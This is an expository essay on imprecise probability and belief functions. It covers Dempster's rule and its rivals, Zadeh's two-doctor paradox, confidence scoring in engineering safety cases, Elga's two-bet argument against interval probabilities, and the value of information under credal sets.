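The geometric rule gives no answer in Gelman's example, because neither of the coin's two sets lies inside X = Y. Gong and Meng therefore use an older puzzle to compare all three rules. Prisoners A, B and C face execution, but officials have picked one of them at random for parole. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard, who cannot lie, names B.

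Before asking the guard, A had a 1/3 chance of living. If C has the parole, the guard had to say B. If A has it, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how likely this guard was to choose B. If that probability is d, A's chance of living after the guard names B is d/(1 + d), which ranges from 0 to ½.

| Updating rule | Chance that A lives, after either answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
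| Generalised Bayes | 0 to ½ | dilation |
| Dempster's | ½ | sure loss |
| Geometric | 0 | sure loss |

Sure loss means that a person who follows the rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an onlooker uses Dempster's rule. Before the guard speaks, the onlooker pays $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if A dies, since it seems to be worth $6.67. After the guard speaks, A's chance of living seems to be ½, so the onlooker pays $4.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if A lives. The two tickets cost $10.50 and together pay $10, so the onlooker loses 50 cents whether A lives or dies, and whichever prisoner the guard names.

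Dempster's rule is mistaken because it in effect assumes that the guard always names B if the guard says B, and always names C if the guard says C, and no guard could do both. The generalised Bayes rule uses the same incompatible guards to reach the upper ends of its two intervals, which Gong and Meng describe as a kind of overfitting. But it also includes all the guards in between, so it does not commit anyone to losing bets.

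Gong and Meng prove that these faults are general. The generalised Bayes rule never causes contraction or sure loss, but its intervals always contain those of Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, so it is the most prone to dilation. If the credal set contains every distribution within the stated bounds, only Dempster's rule can narrow an interval that starts at [0, 1]. The imprecise beta model's interval could narrow from near-ignorance only because the model fixed the strength s.

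Whenever a yes-or-no question dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it contracts the event under the geometric rule, and vice versa. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an invented poll before the 2016 US election. In one version, 40% of people state both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% state only their party, 20% state only their candidate and 20% say nothing. Clinton's support is then between 30% and 70%. Among the members of either party, it is between 17% and 83% under the generalised Bayes rule, 29% and 71% under Dempster's rule, and 33% and 67% under the geometric rule. With the same data, the choice of rule determines whether learning someone's party makes their vote more or less certain.

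How much dilation matters depends on what the interval stands for. Gong and Meng think it is troubling if the interval estimates a true probability, because people collect data to narrow such an estimate. If the ends are prices at which a person would buy and sell bets, as Walley proposed, a wider interval only means that the person turns down more bets, while sure loss is unacceptable. On that view the generalised Bayes rule has the most tolerable fault of the three, although a regulator with a risk limit still has to decide.

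A dilated interval is sometimes enough to decide. Suppose A may trade places with C after hearing the guard's answer. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch to another door after the host has opened a losing one. Under the generalised Bayes rule, A's chance of living is at most ½ and C's is at least ½, so trading places cannot make A worse off. The same is true under the other two rules.

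## Combining evidence from two doctors and in a safety argument

The coin and prisoner examples applied Dempster's rule to a single new report. Analysts mostly use the rule to combine evidence from several sources, and its best-known failure occurs there.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Let two sources assign masses m₁ and m₂ to sets of outcomes. Dempster's rule takes every pair of sets, one from each source, multiplies their masses and gives the product to the outcomes that both sets contain. Some pairs have no outcome in common. Their products add up to the conflict, k, which the rule discards before it rescales the rest to sum to 1. For any non-empty set A,

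m(A) = (sum of m₁(S) × m₂(T) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly A) / (1 − k).

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, points out that this formula assumes that the sources are independent and that it makes sense to divide the conflicting weight among the other sets in proportion to the weight they already have.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised an example that challenges both. Doctor A assigns a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and a 0.01 probability of a brain tumour. Doctor B also assigns 0.01 to a brain tumour, but assigns the other 0.99 to concussion.

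| Doctor A | Doctor B | Product | Shared diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.9801 | none |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.0099 | none |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.0099 | none |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.0001 | tumour |

The conflict is 0.9999, so the rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors considered a tumour the least likely of the diagnoses they allowed. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, gives the same result.

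The answer is less absurd than it looks, because the calculation assumes that both doctors are infallible. Doctor A rules out concussion and Doctor B rules out meningitis, so if both are right, only the tumour is left.

Bayes' rule gives the same result with these zeros. Suppose a Bayesian starts with equal probabilities for the three diseases and treats the two opinions as independent evidence. Multiplying them gives zero for meningitis, zero for concussion and 0.0001 for the tumour, which becomes 1 after rescaling. If each doctor instead moves 0.001 of probability from the disease they favoured to the one they had excluded, the tumour's probability falls from 100% to about 5%. The example therefore shows the risk of using zeros in either method.

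Dezert, Tchamova and Han reject this defence. They built an electronic circuit to combine two equally reliable sources with Zadeh's numbers, and report that its behaviour clearly contradicts Dempster's rule. The circuit may show that some physical processes combine evidence differently, but if the two doctors are never mistaken, the tumour is still the right answer.

### Allowing for unreliable sources

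Real doctors make mistakes, and Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* starts from a witness who might be unreliable. Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car, and in his experience 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. He puts a mass of 0.9 on "a tree fell" and the remaining 0.1 on the set that contains both possibilities, since an unreliable witness may still be right. His belief that a tree fell is 0.9, and his belief that no tree fell is 0, not 0.1.

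Analysts call this step discounting. They multiply each of a source's masses by its reliability and assign the remainder to the set of all outcomes. Pichon (2025) uses the same method in *Introduction to belief functions* to represent a source that works with probability 0.9.

If each doctor is 90% reliable, Doctor A's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on the tumour and 0.1 on the set of all three diseases. Doctor B's become 0.891 on concussion, 0.009 on the tumour and 0.1 on the same set. Meningitis now gets 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891 from the case where A is reliable and B is not, and concussion gets the same amount from the reverse case. The tumour gets 0.0019 in total, mostly from cases where only one doctor is reliable, and 0.01 stays uncommitted. These masses sum to 0.19, and dividing each by that sum gives the 90% row below.

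| Reliability of each doctor | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.057 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.0005 |
| 99% | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.333 |

Even a one in a thousand chance of error removes the paradox. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the chance that exactly one is unreliable rises from 18% before they give their opinions to 95% after they disagree, which is how most people would interpret the disagreement.

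A Bayesian can make the same allowance for an unreliable doctor. If the three diseases start with equal probabilities and an unreliable doctor's opinion gets no weight, the probability of a tumour is 2.8%. The belief function gives a range of 1% to about 6%. The Bayesian figure is inside that range because the Bayesian has divided the uncommitted mass among the three diseases.

Both calculations assume that the doctors' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that they relied on the same scanner, so that both are reliable or neither is. Their disagreement then almost proves that both are unreliable, and 99.9% of the mass stays uncommitted instead of 5%. The assumption about shared errors matters far more here than the choice between probabilities and belief functions.

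Ferson and colleagues' review includes other rules that handle the conflict differently, such as Yager's rule and disjunctive consensus. Yager's rule moves the conflict to the set of all outcomes, which leaves 0.9999 uncommitted in Zadeh's original example. Disjunctive consensus assumes only that at least one source is right, and puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion". *Zadeh Example* gets the disjunctive result from Dempster's rule itself by setting up the problem as a small network. Because the masses don't determine which rule to use, an analyst needs some other reason for choosing one.

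### What a belief of 0.9 means

Bayesians have a deeper objection, about what the numbers mean, that repairing Zadeh's example does not answer. Lindley's urn of coloured balls gives a probability of 0.9 a definite meaning, but Betty's testimony resembles an urn in which 90% of the balls are labelled "tree fell" and the rest are unlabelled.

Pearl describes belief as the "probability of provability", the chance that the evidence is enough to prove a claim. He objects that people making decisions usually want the chance that the claim is true. An engineer with a broken circuit needs to know how likely a component is to be faulty, rather than the chance that the evidence leaves no other explanation.

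Pearl found some tasks where the chance of being forced to a conclusion does matter. For example, the manager of a construction project may want to know how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design. But a conflict in that case means that no schedule meets all the requirements, which can happen, so the rule should not discard it. In diagnosis, discarding conflict makes sense because the patient or circuit must have some consistent condition, but the chance of being forced to a conclusion is the wrong quantity to calculate. The only task Pearl found that suited both discarding conflict and calculating this chance was judging, after a project is finished, whether a decision had been unavoidable.

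He also gives an example in which a belief changes when it should not. Mary will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether her sandwich is ham or turkey, and Peter decides by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the filling, Paul has a 50% chance of winning. Yet his belief that he will win is zero, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. Learning the filling raises his belief to ½, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on these beliefs would pay to learn the filling, although the answer could not affect their chances. The same contraction appeared in Gelman's example.

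Shafer replies that a person's belief need not lie between the beliefs they would have after two opposite answers, unless they know in advance that they will get one of those answers. He adds that credal sets break this principle too. However, he concedes that when someone knows they will get one of the answers, and their belief will rise either way, it seems odd that it has not risen already. This concession covers Pearl's case, because Mary offered to tell Paul what was in the sandwich.

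Rules of the form "if A, then B" cause another problem. Suppose a patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, hepatitis leads to a complication with strength 0.9, and cirrhosis leads to it with strength 0.7. Intuitively, the belief in the complication should be between 0.7 and 0.9. But software for belief functions often assigns each rule's strength to the statement "either not A, or B". The complication then follows only if both rules hold, so its belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Dividing cirrhosis into several types, each with its own rule, would lower the belief further. Pearl thinks that any way of encoding such rules as separate belief functions will cause similar problems.

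Shafer answers the question of meaning by saying that people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with a standard example. Bayesians compare it with a game of chance that decides what is true, while Shafer compares it with a message whose meaning depends on chance. The 0.9 for Betty is how often witnesses like her are reliable, not how often trees fall on cars.

A Bayesian will still want to know how often trees fall on cars. If other evidence puts the chance at 0.01, combining it with Betty's testimony by Dempster's rule gives about 0.09, a very different basis for action from 0.9. Shafer accepts that such frequencies can be evidence, but doubts that a relevant one always exists. He says Pearl might be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles but learn little from it about his own house on a particular sunny afternoon.

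Shafer has also questioned what Bayesian priors mean. *Lindley's Paradox* (Shafer, 1982) considers whether two pieces of glass have the same refractive index. Suppose a measurement is 2.5 standard errors from the index expected if they match, so a significance test would reject a match at the 5% level. If the prior for other kinds of glass is spread evenly over a range 1,000 standard errors wide, the same measurement favours a match by about 17 to 1. Widening the range to 10,000 standard errors raises this to 175 to 1. An analyst who chose the wide prior to express ignorance has in effect claimed strong evidence that any other glass would probably have a very different index. A Bayesian can reply that the analyst should have based the prior on data about real glass, but this is possible only if the analyst has such data.

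### When two sources count as independent

Dempster's rule can also count the same evidence twice. If two doctors report the same diagnosis and each is 90% reliable, the rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. But if both doctors are repeating the result of one laboratory test, the belief should stay at 0.9.

Shafer explains independence with coded messages. Betty chooses a true statement, and Sally encodes it with a code drawn at random from a known list. The recipient decodes the message with every code on the list, and the probability of each code becomes the mass on the statement it produces. Dempster's rule can combine this message with a second one if Sally drew the second code separately and the people who chose the statements did not know the codes. Therefore, only the uncertainties about how to interpret each source have to be independent. The statements can be closely related,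 as they would be if two good doctors examined the same patient.

This lets analysts check, for example, whether the doctors used the same scan, training or records. It can still be hard to apply outside the coded-message story, because nobody draws a doctor's reliability from a list. Pearl accepts that the coded messages justify the rescaling step, since two true statements cannot contradict each other.

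Seidenfeld, in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, identifies two basic departures from Bayesian inference in Shafer's theory: it combines evidence by Dempster's rule instead of conditionalisation, and the belief in "A or B" can exceed the sum of the separate beliefs. Bayesians define independence through the probability of each report given the true diagnosis, which does not always agree with the independence that Dempster's rule requires. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, found that only a restricted family of representations of evidence allows analysts to combine statistically independent observations by Dempster's rule, so showing that two sets of data are independent in the ordinary sense is not enough to justify the rule.

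### Confidence scores in safety cases

Engineers have used these methods to decide how far to trust a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Britain developed safety cases for workplaces with serious hazards, and later extended them to offshore oil platforms and railways. A typical case has a main claim, such as "engineers have dealt with every identified hazard", supported by a claim about each hazard, which is supported in turn by test results, proofs or operating records. Some researchers propose scoring the evidence and using those scores to calculate confidence in the main claim.

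In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Six use belief functions or close relatives of them, five use Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities), and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them as little as possible to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that was not suitable for modification.

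One of the belief function techniques shows where the trouble can arise. An analyst divides each piece of evidence into masses for "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain". For one hazard, a fault tree analysis scores 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and testing scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The conflict between them is 0.19, and Dempster's rule gives a combined score of 0.66/0.81 = 0.815 for "sufficient". The technique then averages the scores for all the hazards with equal weights. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

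| Evidence | Score for the main claim |
|---|---|
| Good for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| A mistake invalidates the proof for one hazard | 0.765 |
| Operating records show one hazard occurring far too often | 0.777 |

All three arguments are acceptable by the technique's own standard, so a manager who relied on the score might approve a system despite direct evidence that it is dangerous. The problem is the averaging, not Dempster's rule. In the last row, Dempster's rule cut the score for the affected hazard from 0.815 to 0.326, but averaging that score with 20 good ones diluted the effect.

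The score also depends on how engineers count hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the score for the case with the invalid proof fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They seem to have divided by 21 although only three hazards remained. The technique's formula gives 0.555, so the drop is smaller but still arbitrary.

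Another belief function technique multiplies instead of averaging. It gave very low confidence in a system with 20 hazards when there was high confidence or better that engineers had dealt with each one. It gave the same result when 19 hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no evidence about the other. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, but their intuition may be partly at fault. If 20 independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. With no assumption about dependence, the Fréchet bounds allow any value from 0 to 95%.

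The Bayesian networks did no better. In one, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another, which modelled the frequency and severity of failures as separate variables, could not distinguish a system whose worst failures were its rarest from one whose worst failures were its most common, although the second was about a million times as risky. A Bayesian can fix these modelling faults with better networks, but the probability axioms did not prevent them.

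Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical support. In one study, 31 students assessed simple arguments, and the technique's results differed from their judgements by about as much as those judgements changed when the students repeated the task. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the technique, so this was not an independent test. The support for the other technique was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. That technique scores a list of hazards partly on whether different people wrote and checked it, and whether information about their competence exists. Graydon and Holloway point out that a list written and checked by two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could therefore get full marks.

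They concluded that nobody should rely on these scores to approve a critical system without strong evidence that they are trustworthy. They did not conclude that belief functions or Bayesian probability are wrong. They suggested testing whether different analysts get similar scores, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

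### A reply that puts logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, think that numbers can still be useful in a more limited role. In their method, assessors first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. They never score an argument with an invalid proof, or with records that contradict it, so good evidence elsewhere cannot hide the problem.

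They reject belief functions for this purpose. In their view, the techniques that use them try to judge in one calculation whether an argument is sound, how well it withstands objections and how strong it is. They accept that belief functions might suit the evidence at the bottom of an argument, but see the many rival combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

Their own method uses ordinary probability, with different formulas for different kinds of argument. It can average confidence across claims that cover separate parts of a problem, and it multiplies confidence levels when a step depends on a background condition. For example, with 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. It would fall almost to zero if nobody trusted the list. This avoids the implausible result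 from the Bayesian network.

The result still depends on how people divide an argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the stronger claim with ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because splitting one test campaign into ten would lower confidence in each part. That is a fair answer for tests, but it is less convincing for hazards, which engineers can often divide in several reasonable ways. The reply also shifts much of the work from the calculation to the people who check the logic, and it does not include the tests of repeatability and accuracy that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in one of their examples as "plucked from the air".

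Barrett and colleagues took the question to AI in a February 2025 paper that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In any safety case, doubt about the argument can outweigh the risk that the argument itself estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose the argument puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, assessors are 99% confident in it, and they think the chance would be 1% if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the argument, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

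A belief function would leave that 1% uncommitted if nobody could say how dangerous the system would be when the argument fails. The risk would then lie between about one in a million and one in 100. If the limit were one in 1,000, the Bayesian assessor would approve the system, while the assessor using bounds would first need evidence about what happens when the argument fails.

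## Interval probabilities and Elga's two bets

An assessor who can say only that a risk lies between one in a million and one in 100 has not shown anyone whether to accept it. Many Bayesians argue that a person whose beliefs are intervals has no coherent way to choose, because coherence requires a single probability for every event.

### What the coherence arguments prove

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti considered a person who will either buy or sell any ticket at a single price. Suppose they price a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at 50 cents. Someone can sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather. If their prices are 60 cents and 30 cents, someone can buy both tickets from them for 90 cents, and they also lose 10 cents. A person can avoid every such guaranteed loss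 only if their prices obey the probability axioms.

De Finetti's argument assumes that the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket is also the lowest price at which they would sell it. Bradley explains that if the two prices may differ, the same reasoning leads to lower and upper probabilities. The argument therefore shows that anyone with a single price for every ticket must set those prices according to the rules of probability, but not that everyone must have single prices.

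In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences between actions satisfy a list of postulates, they choose as if they had one subjective probability distribution and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. One postulate, completeness, requires that for any two actions the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Savage's theorem fails without completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each way of filling in the missing preferences then gives one probability distribution, and together these distributions form a credal set.

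Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) report in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty* that Lindley concluded that a rational decision requires a single distribution. His conclusion follows only if incomplete preferences are irrational, which de Finetti and Savage assumed.

Completeness also has a drawback. If a bet has an expected value of $2 for one side, its expected value for the other is −$2, so a Bayesian who cares only about money must always be willing to take at least one side. This applies even to a coin whose bias nobody knows. A single probability cannot represent the preference of someone who would rather not bet on the coin at all.

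### Two bets that pay $5 together

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) tried to show, without assuming completeness, that intervals lead to bad choices. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single figure seems right for the chance that the next object is more toothpaste, so a defender of intervals might say 10% to 80%.

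Let H be a claim with this interval, and let p be its probability. Someone offers two bets on H, one straight after the other:

| | H true | H false | Expected gain | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 | 5 | $5 |

The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and does not change their mind about H in between. A Bayesian accepts bet A if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, so every Bayesian accepts at least one. With the interval, the expected value of either bet could be positive or negative. Refusing A seems reasonable, and refusing B afterwards seems just as reasonable, but someone who refuses both has turned down a certain $5.

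Elga argues that no perfectly rational person would reject both bets, and that no satisfactory rule for choosing with interval probabilities forbids this. On this argument, perfect rationality requires precise probabilities, but two analysts with the same evidence and different priors could both be rational.

### Four decision rules

The argument depends on how a person with a credal set chooses. Each distribution in the set gives an option an expected value, and four common rules use these values differently:

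- **Gamma-maximin:** choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- **Interval dominance:** reject an option if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.
- **Maximality:** reject an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility:** keep an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

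Gamma-maximin usually selects one option. The other three rules reject some options and leave the person free to choose among the rest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares them using six gambles on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
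| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | gamma-maximin, interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Interval dominance keeps both gambles 1 and 6 because their ranges of expected value overlap. Maximality rejects gamble 6 because gamble 1 has a higher expected value at every permitted chance of heads. Gamma-maximin selects only gamble 5, which has the highest worst-case expected value. E-admissibility rejects gamble 5 because another gamble is always better: gamble 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, gamble 3 between 40% and 67%, and gamble 1 above 67%. Troffaes also points out that picking gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80% gives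 an expected value of 2.40 for any chance of heads, which is better than gamble 5.

In Elga's case, the answer under each rule depends on whether the person considers the bets separately or compares all four possible plans in advance:

| Rule | Each bet considered alone | Plans compared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | refuse both | accept both |
| Interval dominance | accept or refuse either | anything except refusing both |
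| Maximality | accept or refuse either | anything except refusing both |
| E-admissibility | accept or refuse either | anything except refusing both |

Considered alone, bet A could have an expected value as low as −$5 and bet B as low as −$7.50, so gamma-maximin requires the person to refuse each bet, and the other rules permit the same refusals, which Elga finds absurd. Once the person compares whole plans, every rule excludes refusing both bets, because accepting both is worth $5 more under every distribution. The three rules other than gamma-maximin still allow the person to accept only A, which is the best plan if p is below 0.4, or only B, which is the best plan if p is above 0.6.

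### Keeping to the plan

Elga originally thought that a person who followed gamma-maximin could end up refusing both bets, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) and conceded that gamma-maximin escapes the argument. Elga explains that a person who follows this rule and thinks ahead knows that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because B then turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B as well. They are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets.

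Under E-admissibility, a person who plans ahead can still end up with neither bet. Suppose they refuse A and plan to accept B. When B is offered, the rule permits them to accept or refuse it, so they can refuse it without having broken the rule at any step. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed this approach, accepted that result. He held that a person has no obligation to use the same distribution in both choices, and that requiring this would make their judgements too rigid over time.

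Elga considers ways to prevent the second refusal. Refusing A might narrow the person's interval to between 60% and 80%, which would make B attractive. But by the same reasoning, choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket should make someone confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

Alternatively, a person who refuses A might have to keep to a plan to accept B. Elga gives the example of Sally, who is free to refuse B if nobody has offered her A. If she has already refused A, B's payoffs and her beliefs are the same, and she still cares only about money, so Elga sees no reason why she should now have to accept B. Without such a reason, a rule against breaking plans is arbitrary. Some philosophers reply that people who keep to their plans do better in cases like this, and that this is reason enough to keep to them.

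Elga's objection is stronger against Sally than against a safety agency. An agency can publish a plan, assign money to it and hold its staff to it, so abandoning the plan has consequences that Sally's change of mind does not. But the agency has to recognise in advance that the decisions are related. Suppose two offices each judge one of Elga's bets. If they share a single probability, at least one will accept, but if they share an interval and work separately, both may refuse. Bayesians can therefore divide related decisions between offices without the coordination that intervals require.

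Bradley reports that most philosophers now think Elga overstated the case, though they have not agreed on an adequate decision theory for imprecise probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks Elga did not prove his point. However, in the online forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Grilo (2026) shared Elga's paper and its correction and strongly agreed with the conclusion.

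### Walley's buying and selling prices

Walley's theory of lower and upper probabilities, which is older than Elga's argument, explains why the two bets do not make a person incoherent. Let P(X) be the highest price a person would pay for a gamble X. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives three conditions for coherent prices:

- P(X) is at least the lowest possible payoff of X.
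- P(cX) = c × P(X) for any positive number c.
- P(X + Y) ≥ P(X) + P(Y).

A Bayesian's prices satisfy the last condition as an equality, so the price of two gambles together is the sum of their separate prices. Walley also allows the combined price to be higher than that sum, as it is when one gamble insures against losses on the other. In Elga's case, the person's price for bet A is −$5, so someone would have to pay them $5 to accept it, and their price for bet B is −$7.50. The two prices add up to −$12.50, but their price for both bets together is $5.

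Prices that meet these conditions never expose a person to a sure loss. Miranda shows in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that such prices are equivalent to a closed, convex set of precise price systems, each coherent in de Finetti's sense. The person buys only at prices that every system in the set supports.

Walley therefore gives up completeness and keeps coherence. A person who refuses both bets loses no money but misses a guaranteed gain, and Elga thinks this is irrational too. Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse to bet either for or against an event at odds of 1:2, but Seidenfeld was sure that such a person may be rational.

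Walley's answer rebuts the charge of incoherence, because the person would accept the two bets if they were offered as a package. The practical objection remains that someone who makes related decisions one at a time can still miss the $5.

### Do many rules amount to no rule?

A Bayesian can object that the decision now depends on the choice of rule, much as it would otherwise depend on the prior. In Troffaes's example, no gamble is acceptable under both gamma-maximin and E-admissibility. Troffaes says the right rule depends partly on what the decision-maker wants from it, and does not pick one as best.

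The decision rules differ mainly when the evidence does not settle which option is best. If one option is better than all the others under every distribution in the set, gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all select it. With only two options, such as approving or rejecting an activity, maximality and E-admissibility always give the same answer. Maximality permits every option that gamma-maximin or E-admissibility selects, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality does.

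Interval dominance is useful for quick screening. With 100 options, it requires 200 bounds on expected values, while maximality requires 9,900. Interval dominance is less suitable for long sequences of decisions, because analysts cannot use it with dynamic programming, which solves such problems efficiently by working backwards from the last decision.

A more important difference is that gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, when it picks the one with the best worst outcome. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, more options survive when the credal set is larger, so the number of survivors shows how far the evidence has narrowed the choice. An assessor could use maximality to check whether the evidence settles a decision, and leave the decision-maker to apply gamma-maximin if the policy is to be cautious.

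Bradley thinks decisions should be hard when people know little. In his example, a planner sees that climate models predict a moderate sea-level rise on average and builds flood defences that could not cope with a large one. Reporting the full range of scenarios would have prevented this mistake. But a careful Bayesian would not make it either, because expected utility accounts for the probability of a large rise and the damage it would do. The example is better evidence against relying on averages than against precise probabilities.

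Gamma-maximin can also guide repeated choices in which an agent learns from experience. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) considers an agent who repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option has an unknown credal set, and an adversary chooses a distribution from that set in every round. Kosoy gives a learning algorithm and proves a limit on how far its total reward can fall short of what an agent who knew the credal sets could guarantee.

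Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, use the betting argument against Bayesians. They rank actions by their highest expected loss, a form of gamma-maximin, and argue that Bayesians accept some gambles that systematically lose money. De Finetti's argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that Bayesians can avoid sets of bets that lose whatever happens. Bayesians can still lose systematically if their prior is badly wrong about how often each outcome happens.

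### Refusing free information

Gamma-maximin avoids the problem raised by Elga's two bets, but it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Seidenfeld identified this drawback in 2004, and Elga's correction mentions it. Gelman's coin and fight provide a simple example. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Before the witness speaks, heads has probability ½ under every distribution in the credal set, so the ticket has an expected gain of $1 and the person buys it.

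After the witness says whether the coin and the fight matched, the probability of heads dilates to between 0 and 1. The expected gain from the ticket then ranges from −$4 to $6, so a person who follows gamma-maximin refuses it. They know in advance that they will refuse it whichever report they hear. If they cannot buy the ticket first, they would pay up to $1 to keep the witness quiet.

A Bayesian would never do this. If the boxer had a 70% chance of winning, a match would raise the ticket's expected gain to $3, and a mismatch would lower it to −$1. The Bayesian would buy only after a match, which happens half the time, for an average gain of $1.50. The report would be worth 50 cents. If the boxer's chance were between 40% and 60%, the report would be worth nothing, but no distribution in the credal set gives it a negative value.

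The person could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the witness says. That plan has an expected gain of $1 under every distribution. But after hearing the report, they would have to buy a ticket that they should now refuse under gamma-maximin. As with E-admissibility in Elga's case, they need to keep to a plan that they would not choose at the later step. A Bayesian who updates by conditionalisation has no such conflict, because the best plan beforehand is still the best choice afterwards. This is a better argument for precise probabilities than the two bets, since it also applies to people who think ahead.

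### What a study is worth

People who commission research need to know how much information is worth, as well as whether to accept it for free. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes two ways of calculating this with a credal set. An analyst can fix a decision rule and calculate how much someone who follows it would gain from the information. Or the analyst can calculate the ordinary Bayesian value under each distribution in the set and report the lowest and highest results, which Iskandar calls an envelope.

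Iskandar avoids negative values of information by having the decision-maker choose a policy before the information arrives. The policy specifies what to do after each possible result. Since it can prescribe the same action for every result, the information cannot make the decision-maker worse off by the standard they started with. This assumes they will keep to the policy.

The two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose one action gains $1 in state 1 and loses $1 in state 2, another does the reverse, and we know nothing about which state holds. A Bayesian who gives state 1 a probability x would pay up to 1 − |2x − 1| dollars to learn the state. This amount is $1 if x is ½ and $0 if x is 0 or 1, so the envelope runs from $0 to $1.

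Under gamma-maximin, each action has a worst expected value of −$1 without the information. With the information, the decision-maker always gains $1, so the information is worth $2. Someone who used this figure as a research budget could pay $1.50 for a study worth at most $1 under every distribution in the set. The excess disappears if the decision-maker can toss a fair coin to choose between the actions, because this raises the worst expected value without the information to zero. But a health service may not be able to choose treatments at random.

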